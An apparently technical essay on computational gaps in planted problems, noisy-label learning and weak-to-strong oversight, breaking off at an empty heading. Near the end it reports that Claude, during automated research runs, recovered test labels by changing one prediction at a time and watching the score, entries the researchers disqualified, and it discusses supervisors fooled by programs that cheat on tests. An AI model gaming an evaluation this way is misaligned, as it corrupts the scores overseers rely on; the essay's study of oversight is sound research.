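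Researchers usually use polynomials of degree a little above log n as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms, because spectral methods need about that degree. Suppose noise gives a matrix eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and a signal adds an eigenvalue of 2. The sum of the 20th powers of the eigenvalues is a degree-20 polynomial in the matrix entries. For a matrix with a million rows, noise contributes at most a million to this sum, while the signal contributes 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. So a degree proportional to log n is enough to detect a clearly separated eigenvalue.

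### Why Hopkins required noise and symmetry

In his 2018 PhD thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned this rule of thumb into a precise conjecture. It covers null distributions with independent entries and planted distributions that stay the same under any relabelling of the n items, as planted clique does. He conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded at some degree of at least (log n)^(1+c), for a fixed c above zero, then no polynomial-time test can distinguish a noisy version of the planted data from the null with an error rate that shrinks to zero. In the noisy version, a fixed fraction of the planted data is replaced with fresh noise.

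The noise condition excludes methods that depend on exact equations. Take n unknown bits and m equations, each specifying whether the sum of three randomly chosen bits is even or odd. In the planted case, a hidden assignment satisfies every equation. In the null case, coin flips decide whether each equation specifies even or odd. Once m is well above n, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly tells the two cases apart. But low-degree polynomials fail until m reaches about n^(3/2). With 10,000 unknowns, they need about a million equations, while a few tens of thousands are enough for Gaussian elimination. Statistical query and sum-of-squares bounds also wrongly predict that the problem is hard in this range.

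Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so even a small fraction of wrong equations soon corrupts the rest. Researchers believe that n^(3/2) is the true threshold when such errors are present. Lattice reduction, which looks for short vectors in a lattice, is similarly fragile. It can find a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space for any d up to n − 1, whereas low-degree polynomials need d well below √n. The standard version of planted clique is itself noiseless in Hopkins's sense, since random changes to the edges would break the clique, so his conjecture never covered it.

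The symmetry condition was meant to rule out examples built from error-correcting codes. A code is a set of long bit strings, called codewords, chosen so that a decoder can repair one after some of its bits flip. Justin Holmgren and Wein observed in 2021 that in suitable codes, any small group of bits in a random codeword looks exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the codeword from random bits. A fast decoder can still recognise a slightly damaged codeword, because a random string is almost never close to one. Randomly shuffling the bits hides their original positions from the decoder.

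*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example without this symmetry. It uses systems of even-or-odd equations in which every small group of equations involves many different variables, a property called expansion. Expansion implies both low-degree and sum-of-squares lower bounds, and several researchers had conjectured that it makes noisy equations hard to recognise. Yet a decoder solves these systems in time polynomial in the number of equations, even when a third of the right-hand sides are flipped.

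### A linear-time test that survives noise

Hopkins's conjecture inspired a more general version, in which failure at degree D suggests a running time of about n^D. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted that version with an example that meets all of Hopkins's conditions. The example hides the values of random polynomials in a graph and shuffles the graph's vertices. The advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n, which predicts nearly exponential time. But a test succeeds in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n), by running a decoder on every ordered choice of about log n vertices that might reveal how to read the rest. The polynomial-time conjecture survived because n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial.

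It survived for about a year. In July 2026 Songtao Mao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, refuted it. The construction that Mao (2026) describes in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* gives each vertex a hidden string of bits whose length is proportional to log n. Fixed polynomials of degree at most r turn this string into a longer vector of bits. A random rule B, linear in each of its two inputs, then decides whether vertices i and j have an edge:

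$$X_{ij}=B(v_i,v_j).$$

Finally, a random shuffle hides which vertex has which vector. Mao chooses the vectors so that no small group is linearly dependent. As a result, any small set of edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, and the advantage is zero up to a degree proportional to (log n)^(r−1). Since r can be any whole number from 3 up, this degree is well above the one in the conjecture.

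The test looks at a small part of the graph:

1. Choose a set of "anchor" vertices, numbering a constant times log n, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write a column of 0s and 1s recording its edges to the anchors.
3. Extend each column with the products of its entries, up to s entries at a time, where s is a small constant times log n. For example, the column (1, 0, 1) gains the pairwise products 0, 1 and 0.
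4. Check by Gaussian elimination whether some of the extended columns add up to zero, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If so, answer "planted".

In a random graph, the extended columns almost never have such a dependence. In a planted graph, each original entry is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's hidden bits, so a product of s entries has degree at most rs. Mao sets the constants so that the space of all such polynomials has dimension below n^(1/4). The noise leaves more columns than that intact, so some of them must add up to zero.

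Gaussian elimination still works despite the noise here because each column depends on few edges. With 60 anchors and 1% of the edges replaced, about 55% of the columns contain no replaced edge, and the other columns can't undo a dependence among them. The proof requires the noise rate to be small, but a fixed positive rate is enough to refute the conjecture. The test takes O(n²) time, proportional to the size of the graph, and a variant that reads only part of the graph is faster.

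Mao built this with OpenAI's GPT models. Mao first asked GPT 5.4 whether certain code-based constructions could be made symmetric without losing their fast decoder, and its answer was no. Mao then looked for traces of the codes in the eigenvalues of shuffled matrices. That didn't give both a clear enough separation and zero advantage, so Mao took further ideas about choosing the vectors to GPT 5.6, and several rounds of discussion produced the final construction and the rank argument. Mao later used GPT 6 to help reduce the running time from polynomial to linear in the input size. Mao checked and simplified every proof.

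A repaired conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is applied. Mao leaves open which natural condition would do this.

### What low-degree failure does rule out

Even a vanishing advantage rules out less than it might seem to, because it compares only averages, and two quantities with the same average can behave differently. For example, a quantity that is always 0 has the same average as one that is +1 or −1 with equal odds. Hsieh and colleagues therefore asked which tests provably fail when the advantage vanishes and the planted data contain noise.

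Their strongest theorem concerns strings of n bits whose distribution doesn't depend on the order of the bits. If the advantage vanishes at a degree proportional to log n, no test can distinguish the noisy string from coin flips, however long it runs. An ideal overseer then fails too, so there is no gap. The proof uses the fact that only the number of 1s in such a string carries information.

The theorem is weaker for graphs and matrices, which have much more room for hidden structure, as Mao's example shows. For matrices with Gaussian noise, Hsieh and colleagues prove that every test based on the count of one fixed pattern, such as triangles, fails. This applies to sparse PCA with sparsity n^0.4 and signal strength n^0.3, which lies inside the gap. To exclude spectral methods, they would need the same result for patterns whose size grows like log n, which they haven't yet proved.

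The main reason to trust the method is therefore its record. Wein lists dozens of problems, from group testing to Gaussian mixtures, in which low-degree polynomials fail at or near the point where the best known fast algorithms do. He calls this "a resounding success". This record makes the method a good guide to what current techniques can achieve, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm that nobody has found.

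Some exceptions also arise in problems that weren't designed to be counterexamples. In one standard model, a label passes down a branching tree with random errors, and the task is to infer the label at the root from those at the tips. A fast algorithm called belief propagation does this as well as possible, while low-degree polynomials fail over part of the parameter range. Mao also cites a 2026 result by He Jia and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan in which a fast, noise-tolerant algorithm for robust subspace recovery does better than the method predicts.

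Researchers still use low-degree bounds, but more cautiously. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) assumes the conjecture only for "sufficiently nice" distributions, a phrase nobody has defined. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, cite Mao's counterexample and call their own bounds conjectural evidence. One of their problems is to detect a clique whose edge weights have a shifted average, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a million vertices and a clique of 100, exhaustive search needs a shift of about 0.1, but low-degree polynomials need about 1, ignoring smaller factors. Zongming Ma and Yihong Wu had already obtained matching thresholds in 2015 by a reduction from planted clique.

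This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between low-degree, statistical query and sum-of-squares bounds, because those bounds are closely related. Matthew Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that low-degree and statistical query lower bounds are equivalent under fairly mild conditions. Many sum-of-squares proofs also contain a low-degree bound. The evidence is strongest for noisy problems without algebraic structure, where a reduction and a low-degree bound give the same threshold and years of work have produced no better algorithm. For a new problem with only a low-degree bound, a gap is a reasonable guess, but an undiscovered algebraic algorithm could refute it.

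### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Cryptographers also rely on problems that have long resisted attack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

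The announcement shows that AI systems can find weaknesses in mathematics the internet depends on, even when experts have scrutinized it for years without finding them. This is a reason to be less confident in any hardness assumption supported mainly by failed attempts to break it, including the planted clique conjecture.

But it doesn't show that planted clique, or any other statistical problem, has a fast algorithm. A weakness might make an attack a thousand times faster and still leave the running time exponential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours from the preceding days that AI models were close to solving P versus NP. The joint statement doesn't support them. A practical algorithm for every problem in NP would also break the post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

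An attack on lattice problems would matter more directly, because some statistical hardness results depend on those problems being hard. Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption a few days earlier, but according to Caputo and colleagues, independent cryptographers judged it impractical. According to the joint statement, the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography.

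Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that such stress tests strengthen cryptography. A successful test can also settle a question quickly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys within a few hours. The AES result only speeds up an attack, so checking it requires a proof, and experts must confirm that the proof establishes the right statement. A fast algorithm for planted clique would be as easy to test as the HAWK attack,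 because anyone could run it on fresh graphs and check the edges of whatever it returns.

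## Do noisy labels create a computational gap?

Learning from a fallible supervisor's labels is much like solving a planted problem. The hidden structure is the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the supervisor's mistakes are part of the noise. In *More Supervision, Less Computation*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2016) worked out the statistical and computational thresholds for a simple case and showed how the gap between them depends on label quality.

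In this model, each example is a list of d measurements and belongs to one of two classes with equal probability. Within a class, the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, and the class averages differ on at most s of them. Each label is correct with probability (1 + α)/2, independently of everything else. Every label is correct when α = 1, and the labels are coin flips when α = 0. For values in between, one can think of a fraction α of the labels as copied from the truth and the rest as random.

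The learner receives n labelled examples and must decide whether the two classes differ. If the measurements are independent and have variance 1, the signal strength γ is the squared distance between the two class averages. As with planted cliques, detecting the difference is no harder than recovering it.

### Two ways to find the difference

One way is to use the labels. For each measurement, the learner subtracts the average among examples with label 0 from the average among examples with label 1. Wrong labels mix the classes and shrink the true difference to α times its size. If the signal is spread evenly over s measurements, the difference in each is α√(γ/s). The largest chance difference across all d measurements is about √((log d)/n), so the signal stands out once γ is around s log d/(α²n). This method is fast because it takes only d subtractions.

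The other way is to ignore the labels. Mixing two classes with different averages adds variance along the direction in which they differ, and finding that direction is a sparse PCA problem. Exhaustive search over sets of s measurements succeeds when γ is about √(s log d/n), whereas the best known fast methods need γ to be about √(s²/n).

A learner can use whichever way works at the lower signal strength, so the two thresholds are

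$$\gamma_{\text{ideal}}\approx\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{n}},\;\frac{s\log d}{\alpha^2 n}\right\},\qquad \gamma_{\text{efficient}}\approx\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}},\;\frac{s\log d}{\alpha^2 n}\right\}.$$

In this model, the gap already exists when the data are unlabelled, so label noise doesn't create it. Labels that are accurate enough let a fast method avoid the gap.

### A million examples

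Take a million examples, a sparsity of 625 and log d = 16, which means about 8.9 million measurements. Ignoring constant factors, the thresholds are:

| Labels that are correct | Signal an ideal overseer needs | Signal an efficient overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 66% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.625 |

When at least about 66% of the labels are correct, comparing averages does at least as well as exhaustive search on the unlabelled data, so there is no computational gap. Below 66%, the labels no longer help the ideal overseer, even though about 300,000 of them may still be copies of the true labels. They still help the efficient overseer until accuracy falls to about 56%. At or below that level, the efficient overseer needs a signal of 0.625, while 0.1 is enough for the ideal overseer, which can search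 through about 10²⁸⁶⁵ sets of measurements.

All of these signals are weak. At γ = 0.5, even someone who knew exactly how the classes differ would classify only about 64% of new examples correctly. But that is better than a supervisor who is right 56% of the time, so an ideal overseer could learn to outperform its supervisor where an efficient overseer could not even tell that the classes differ.

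More labels of the same quality would also close the gap. It closes once α exceeds (s log d/n)^(1/4), which takes about 48 million examples instead of one million when the labels are 56% correct.

Yi and colleagues prove their computational lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data. For labels of intermediate quality, the bound falls short of the stated threshold by a factor of log d, which is 16 here. The proven bound therefore gives a gap only when fewer than about 54% of the labels are correct, and the full gap only below about 52%. Yi and colleagues expect a more careful analysis to remove this factor of log d. For the case with no useful labels, reductions from planted clique also indicate that sparse PCA is hard in this range.

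### Parities, with and without errors

Noise can impair learning much more when the rule is a *parity function*, which returns 0 if the sum of a hidden subset of the input bits is even and 1 if it is odd. Changing any one of these bits reverses the answer, so a learner that has found all but one of them still does no better than chance on random inputs.

If every label is correct, Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than n random examples of n bits each. It works because a new input is the sum of some earlier inputs, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and its label is the sum of their labels. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, calculate what happens when each label is wrong independently with probability η. The sum of m labels is then correct with probability

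$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\eta)^m .$$

With 200 bits, a new input is typically the sum of about 100 earlier ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 100 labels is correct about 50.00000001% of the time, which is too close to chance to be useful.

About 500 noisy labels would still be enough for an ideal overseer to find the answer, because it could try all 2²⁰⁰ subsets and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Independent errors at a rate as low as 10% therefore create a computational gap that doesn't exist when the labels are correct.

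Blum and colleagues also found an algorithm that does somewhat better than exhaustive search by adding up fewer labels. For 200 bits, it could work like this:

1. Divide the bits into four blocks of 50.
2. Group the examples that agree on the last block, and add one member of each group to all the others. The last block of every sum is then zero.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining input is now a sum of eight original ones, with nonzero bits only in the first block.
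4. Look for a sum whose only nonzero bit is the first. The sum of its eight labels reveals whether that bit belongs to the hidden subset, and it is correct 58% of the time.
5. Repeat with new examples and take a majority vote, then treat the other bits in the same way.

But finding enough matches takes about 4 × 2⁵⁰ examples, or 4.5 quadrillion, on each pass. In general, the algorithm's running time and the number of labels it needs are both 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential.

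It remains among the best algorithms known. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the alternatives, including one that takes 2^O(n/log log n) time but needs only polynomially many labels. None runs in polynomial time at a fixed noise rate, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no algorithm can. The evidence for that assumption is still mostly that nobody has found a fast algorithm. Aggarwal and colleagues derive hardness at low noise rates from a worst-case problem, but they acknowledge that the problem is non-standard and that, as far as they know, nobody has studied it independently.

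Parities that depend on only a few bits are easier to learn. If the hidden subset contains k of the n bits, exhaustive search takes about nᵏ steps. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm improves the exponent by more than a constant factor. With 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million subsets of three, which a computer can check quickly, but 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten.

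### Does gradient descent see only averages?

Parity is also the standard example of why statistical query bounds might apply to neural networks. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to an average over a batch of examples. Each term of that average is computed from a single example, so the average is a statistical query. Yi and colleagues say their model covers gradient methods for maximising likelihood.

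Any two parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, which makes them especially hard to learn with statistical queries. According to a theorem that Blum and colleagues cite, a statistical query algorithm needs either about 6 × 10¹⁹ queries or answers accurate to about one part in 6 × 10¹⁹ to do even slightly better than chance on 200-bit parities. Estimating an average that accurately would take more than 10³⁹ examples. The theorem holds even when every label is correct, although Gaussian elimination can then find the parity from little more than 200 examples.

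Whether real training has the same weakness depends partly on whether it reuses examples. The error in a statistical query can be arbitrary, but a gradient computed on a fixed training set is an exact function of those examples, and its small deviations from the true average contain information about them. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent on a fixed training set, with precise enough gradients, can simulate any polynomial-time learner that works from the same examples, including Gaussian elimination. Their proof uses networks designed for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that an ordinary network would learn parities. They also showed that when the precision is too coarse for the batch size, stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can.

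Reusing examples can also help more ordinary networks. In 2024 Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that two-layer networks trained repeatedly on the same batch can learn some functions from far fewer examples than a single pass over fresh data would need. The first step changes the network's output on each example by an amount that depends on the example's label. The second gradient therefore contains products of the label with itself, which can correlate with the hidden rule even when the label alone does not.

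This reuse avoids a narrower set of bounds, which cover only algorithms that average the label multiplied by some function of the input, but the bounds on statistical queries in general still apply. It also helps little when the labels are yes-or-no verdicts, because the square of +1 or −1 is always 1. No form of reuse is known to help with noisy parity, where even algorithms with full access to the individual examples are slow.

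### When some examples are noisier than others

In both of these models, errors are independent and equally likely on every example. Researchers have studied other kinds of error mainly for *halfspaces*, which are rules, such as simple linear classifiers, that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

Polynomial-time algorithms can learn halfspaces to any desired accuracy when each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability η. These flips shrink the correlation between the label and any function of the input by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so a learner can correct for them by dividing by that factor. For the same reason, any rule that statistical-query algorithms can learn from correct labels can also be learned from labels with independent flips.

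*Massart noise* lets the flip rate vary from one example to another, up to a maximum η below one half, and the learner doesn't know the individual rates. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) notes that this should make learning easier in terms of information, since some labels become more reliable and none less. But a fast learner can no longer correct its averages by a single factor. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that until shortly before its publication, no known efficient algorithm could get the error down to even 49% when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

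An algorithm from 2019 solved that problem by guaranteeing an error of at most η + ε, for any small ε. This bound can still be much higher than the best possible error. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 10% of the time on a few difficult examples and almost never on the rest, so that the best halfspace disagrees with only 0.1% of the labels. The algorithm's guarantee is still only that the error will be at most about 10%.

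Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that this is close to the best a fast learner can do in general. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when the best halfspace has an error close to zero and the learner may output a rule that isn't a halfspace.

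Their assumption concerns *learning with errors*, or LWE. An LWE solver receives random vectors x, each with a number y, and all arithmetic wraps around at some number q. Either every y is the inner product of x with one hidden vector, plus a small error, or the y's are random, and the solver must decide which. Diakonikolas and colleagues turn these samples into labelled points by keeping only those with suitable values of y. If there is a hidden vector, the positive and negative points fall into different narrow bands along its direction, and a polynomial inequality separates them except for a little Massart noise. Treating each term of the polynomial as a feature turns the inequality into a halfspace. If the y's are random, the labels are almost independent of the points. A learner that achieves low error whenever there is a hidden vector could therefore tell the two cases apart.

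The proof assumes that LWE resists every algorithm that runs in time 2^(n^c) for a fixed c below 1, which is a stronger condition than having no polynomial-time algorithm. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves some versions of LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). For large n, this subexponential time still exceeds 2^(n^c) for any such c, so the result does not contradict the assumption. Anthropic's recent work on lattices does not contradict it either. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main new attack needs a quantum computer and exploits the algebraic structure of certain lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on cryptosystems based on the unstructured lattices that correspond to plain LWE.

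The distribution of the inputs matters too, because the reduction produces points in a very particular arrangement that real data may not share. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm for Gaussian inputs that runs in polynomial time for any fixed η below one half, as long as neither answer is too rare. The problem is also easier when no example lies close to the boundary between the classes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that Massart noise then requires no more examples than the best known methods need for independent flips. With a margin of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is around 40,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But their guarantee is again η + ε, and they cite statistical query bounds as strong evidence that fast algorithms can't generally match the best halfspace even with a margin.

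*Agnostic noise* is the most hostile kind, because an adversary may choose which labels to change. Under Massart noise, chance selects a fraction η of the examples, and the adversary can only choose which of those to mislabel. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that under agnostic noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can do meaningfully better than guessing, even when some halfspace agrees with nearly every label. This result assumes that a certain refutation problem for random even-or-odd constraints is hard.

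### Which errors does a weak supervisor make?

Independent flips are a poor model of a weak supervisor, which makes more mistakes on some examples than on others. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider Massart noise more realistic partly because error rates vary like this in settings such as human annotation.

Massart noise reasonably describes the errors of a large pool of annotators. If each example goes to one annotator chosen at random, its flip rate is the share of the pool that would label it wrong. The Massart condition then requires a clear majority of the pool to be right about every example. That may hold for routine questions, but it fails for any question that most annotators get wrong, and scalable oversight is largely meant for such questions.

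A single weak model fits the condition even less well. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, its flip rate on each example is either 0 or 1, and asking again gives no new information. Of these three kinds of noise, only the agnostic kind covers such a supervisor. But the agnostic hardness results concern errors arranged in the worst possible way for the learner, whereas the small models that Burns and colleagues used as supervisors erred because they were less capable. Showing that learning from such a supervisor is computationally hard would require a hardness result for the distribution of errors that weak models actually make.

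Systematic errors can also remove the signal altogether. Suppose a supervisor approves every program that passes a set of tests, including programs that cheat on them. The rule "passes the tests" then agrees with every label, while "does what the user wants" disagrees with some. In agnostic learning, success means agreement with the labels, so the first rule would count as perfect. Even with unlimited computation, an overseer that had only these labels would have no reason to prefer the second rule. It would need other evidence that the supervisor had been fooled.

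## What explains the shortfall of weak-to-strong training?

Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker models. The strong models also had evidence about the right answers from pretraining, but they still fell short of identical models trained on correct labels. A computational gap, missing information, or a poor training method could each explain this shortfall.

### The 2023 experiment

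The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The weak supervisor was a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, and the student was a larger model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels for new examples. For each task, the researchers measured both models' accuracy. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its accuracy the strong ceiling.

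They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}} .$$

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics and sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
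| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling (predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred) | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. On the language questions, the researchers added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, they used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next. Neither change helped on every task, and recovery in reward modelling remained poor.

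Burns and colleagues also warned that their set-up might make the problem too easy. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well enough to imitate human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have had no ready-made way to imitate a small model's mistakes.

### Recovery in 2026

Weak-to-strong training now recovers nearly all of the performance gap on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97%.

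One method Claude found, with a PGR of 78%, estimates the probability that the supervisor is wrong on each example. This probability varies between examples, as it does under Massart noise. The method uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's prediction, trains the student on the result, and repeats the process with the improved student.

The best method also worked on other tasks, though less reliably. Anthropic reports a PGR of 94% on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code, the latter still twice what the hand-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's own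 opinion properly, since they only asked it to choose between A and B without reasoning first.

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer was correct. They trained it on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to another set, and kept only the labels it rated most reliable. In five of eight comparisons on general-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct labels, and in one they did better.

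Their measure of recovery starts from the student's accuracy before training, rather than the supervisor's. The choice matters a great deal, as their results for the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2-13B show. Its supervisor answered 43.1% of the general-knowledge questions correctly.

| Training of the student | Accuracy | Recovery from the untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
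| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The 2023 formula gives this student a PGR of 81% before it receives any labels. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student could already answer most of the questions correctly.

In chess, the same student solved 41.5% of puzzles after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on correct ones. Its supervisor solved 28.5%, so the PGR was only 50%. But with Qwen3, a different family of models, the student solved more puzzles after training on filtered labels (44.1%) than on correct ones (39.9%), because the filter had picked a better set of puzzles to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%.

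### Information, computation and method

Write W for the supervisor's accuracy, S for the student's and C for the ceiling. Let I be the accuracy that an ideal overseer would reach with the same weak labels, the same unlabelled examples and full access to the strong model. Let F be the accuracy of the best fast method with the same evidence. The shortfall then has three parts:

$$1-\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{C-I}{C-W}+\frac{I-F}{C-W}+\frac{F-S}{C-W}.$$

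The first part of the shortfall is information that neither the labels nor the model contains. The second is information that they contain but no fast method can extract. The third is information that a better fast method would recover.

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with problem size, so for a single pair of models F has to mean the best accuracy within a fixed limit on computation, averaged over many tasks to rule out methods with the answers built in. The ceiling comes from ordinary training on a limited number of correct labels, so an ideal overseer might exceed it, which would make the first part negative.

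An experiment measures only W, S and C. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, for a PGR of 50%. Each of the following would produce exactly those numbers:

| What went wrong | Best fast method | Ideal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence fits two rules equally well, and the student learned the wrong one or a compromise | 75% | 75% |
| The evidence identifies the right rule, but finding it means searching through 2²⁰⁰ candidates | 75% | 90% |
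| The student memorised mistakes that a better training method would have ignored | 90% | 90% |

The PGR is 50% in all three cases, but the remedy differs. In the first, the overseer needs new evidence. In the second, new evidence might help by making the search easier, but a better algorithm would not. In the third, the overseer needs a better algorithm.

Progress on a fixed task is more informative than a single score. If a new fast method does better with the same labels and the same models, it must have reduced the third part of the shortfall. Wen and colleagues removed 74 points of a 77-percentage-point shortfall, which would leave at most three points for information and computation together.

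That calculation is slightly too generous, because Claude could submit predictions for scoring as often as it liked, and each score gave it information about the correct answers that an overseer with only weak labels would not have. In some runs, Claude worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, though the researchers disqualified those entries. The transfer to mathematics is cleaner evidence, since the researchers adjusted only the method's settings, and it leaves at most six points.

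The same argument doesn't apply to trust functions, because they rely on correct answers to other questions and so give the overseer more evidence as well as a better method. The 47% on code could have any of the three causes, since one method's failure is not evidence of how well the best method would do.

### When mistakes are hard to copy

Unlike experiments, theory can show which part of the shortfall arises under stated assumptions. A first puzzle is why a student trained to reproduce its supervisor's labels would ever outperform the supervisor.

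Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, base their explanation on neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of the same film review. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't copy the mistake without getting the paraphrases wrong, so it fits the labels best by ignoring the mistake.

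Their theorem requires two things. The student must usually give neighbours the same answer, and the data must have a property called *expansion*. Roughly, if the student is right about some share of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must include at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.85, a student that is right about 90% of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours covering at least 76% of the mislabelled ones, and it gets those right as well. If the student always agrees with itself on neighbours, and the supervisor's error rate is a, then

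$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with the labels}+a\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right).$$

When c is above two thirds, the second term is negative, so the student can be more accurate than its agreement with the labels would suggest.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews from IMDb. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. On the negative reviews that it labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, and the measured c was 0.85. A tighter version of the bound limited the student's error to 5%, and the actual error was at most 4% in five runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and c was 0.50. The bound was 37%, higher than the rule's own error rate, so it did not guarantee any improvement. The student's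 error was as high as 35%.

The type of student also matters. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by looking for the two words, in which case it learns nothing more. The students in the experiment instead used text representations from a pretrained model, in which reviews with similar meanings lie close together. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found in their own experiments that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

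The limit in this theory is statistical. It depends on how the supervisor's mistakes are distributed among the examples and on what the student can represent, not on running time. It limits only what the theory can guarantee, and a student may still do well when c is low. Computational hardness does arise in checking whether the data have the expansion property. Checking this exactly for every possible set of examples is coNP-complete, so no fast method is likely to work on every data set. But a student can benefit from expansion without anyone checking for it.

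### The error that remains

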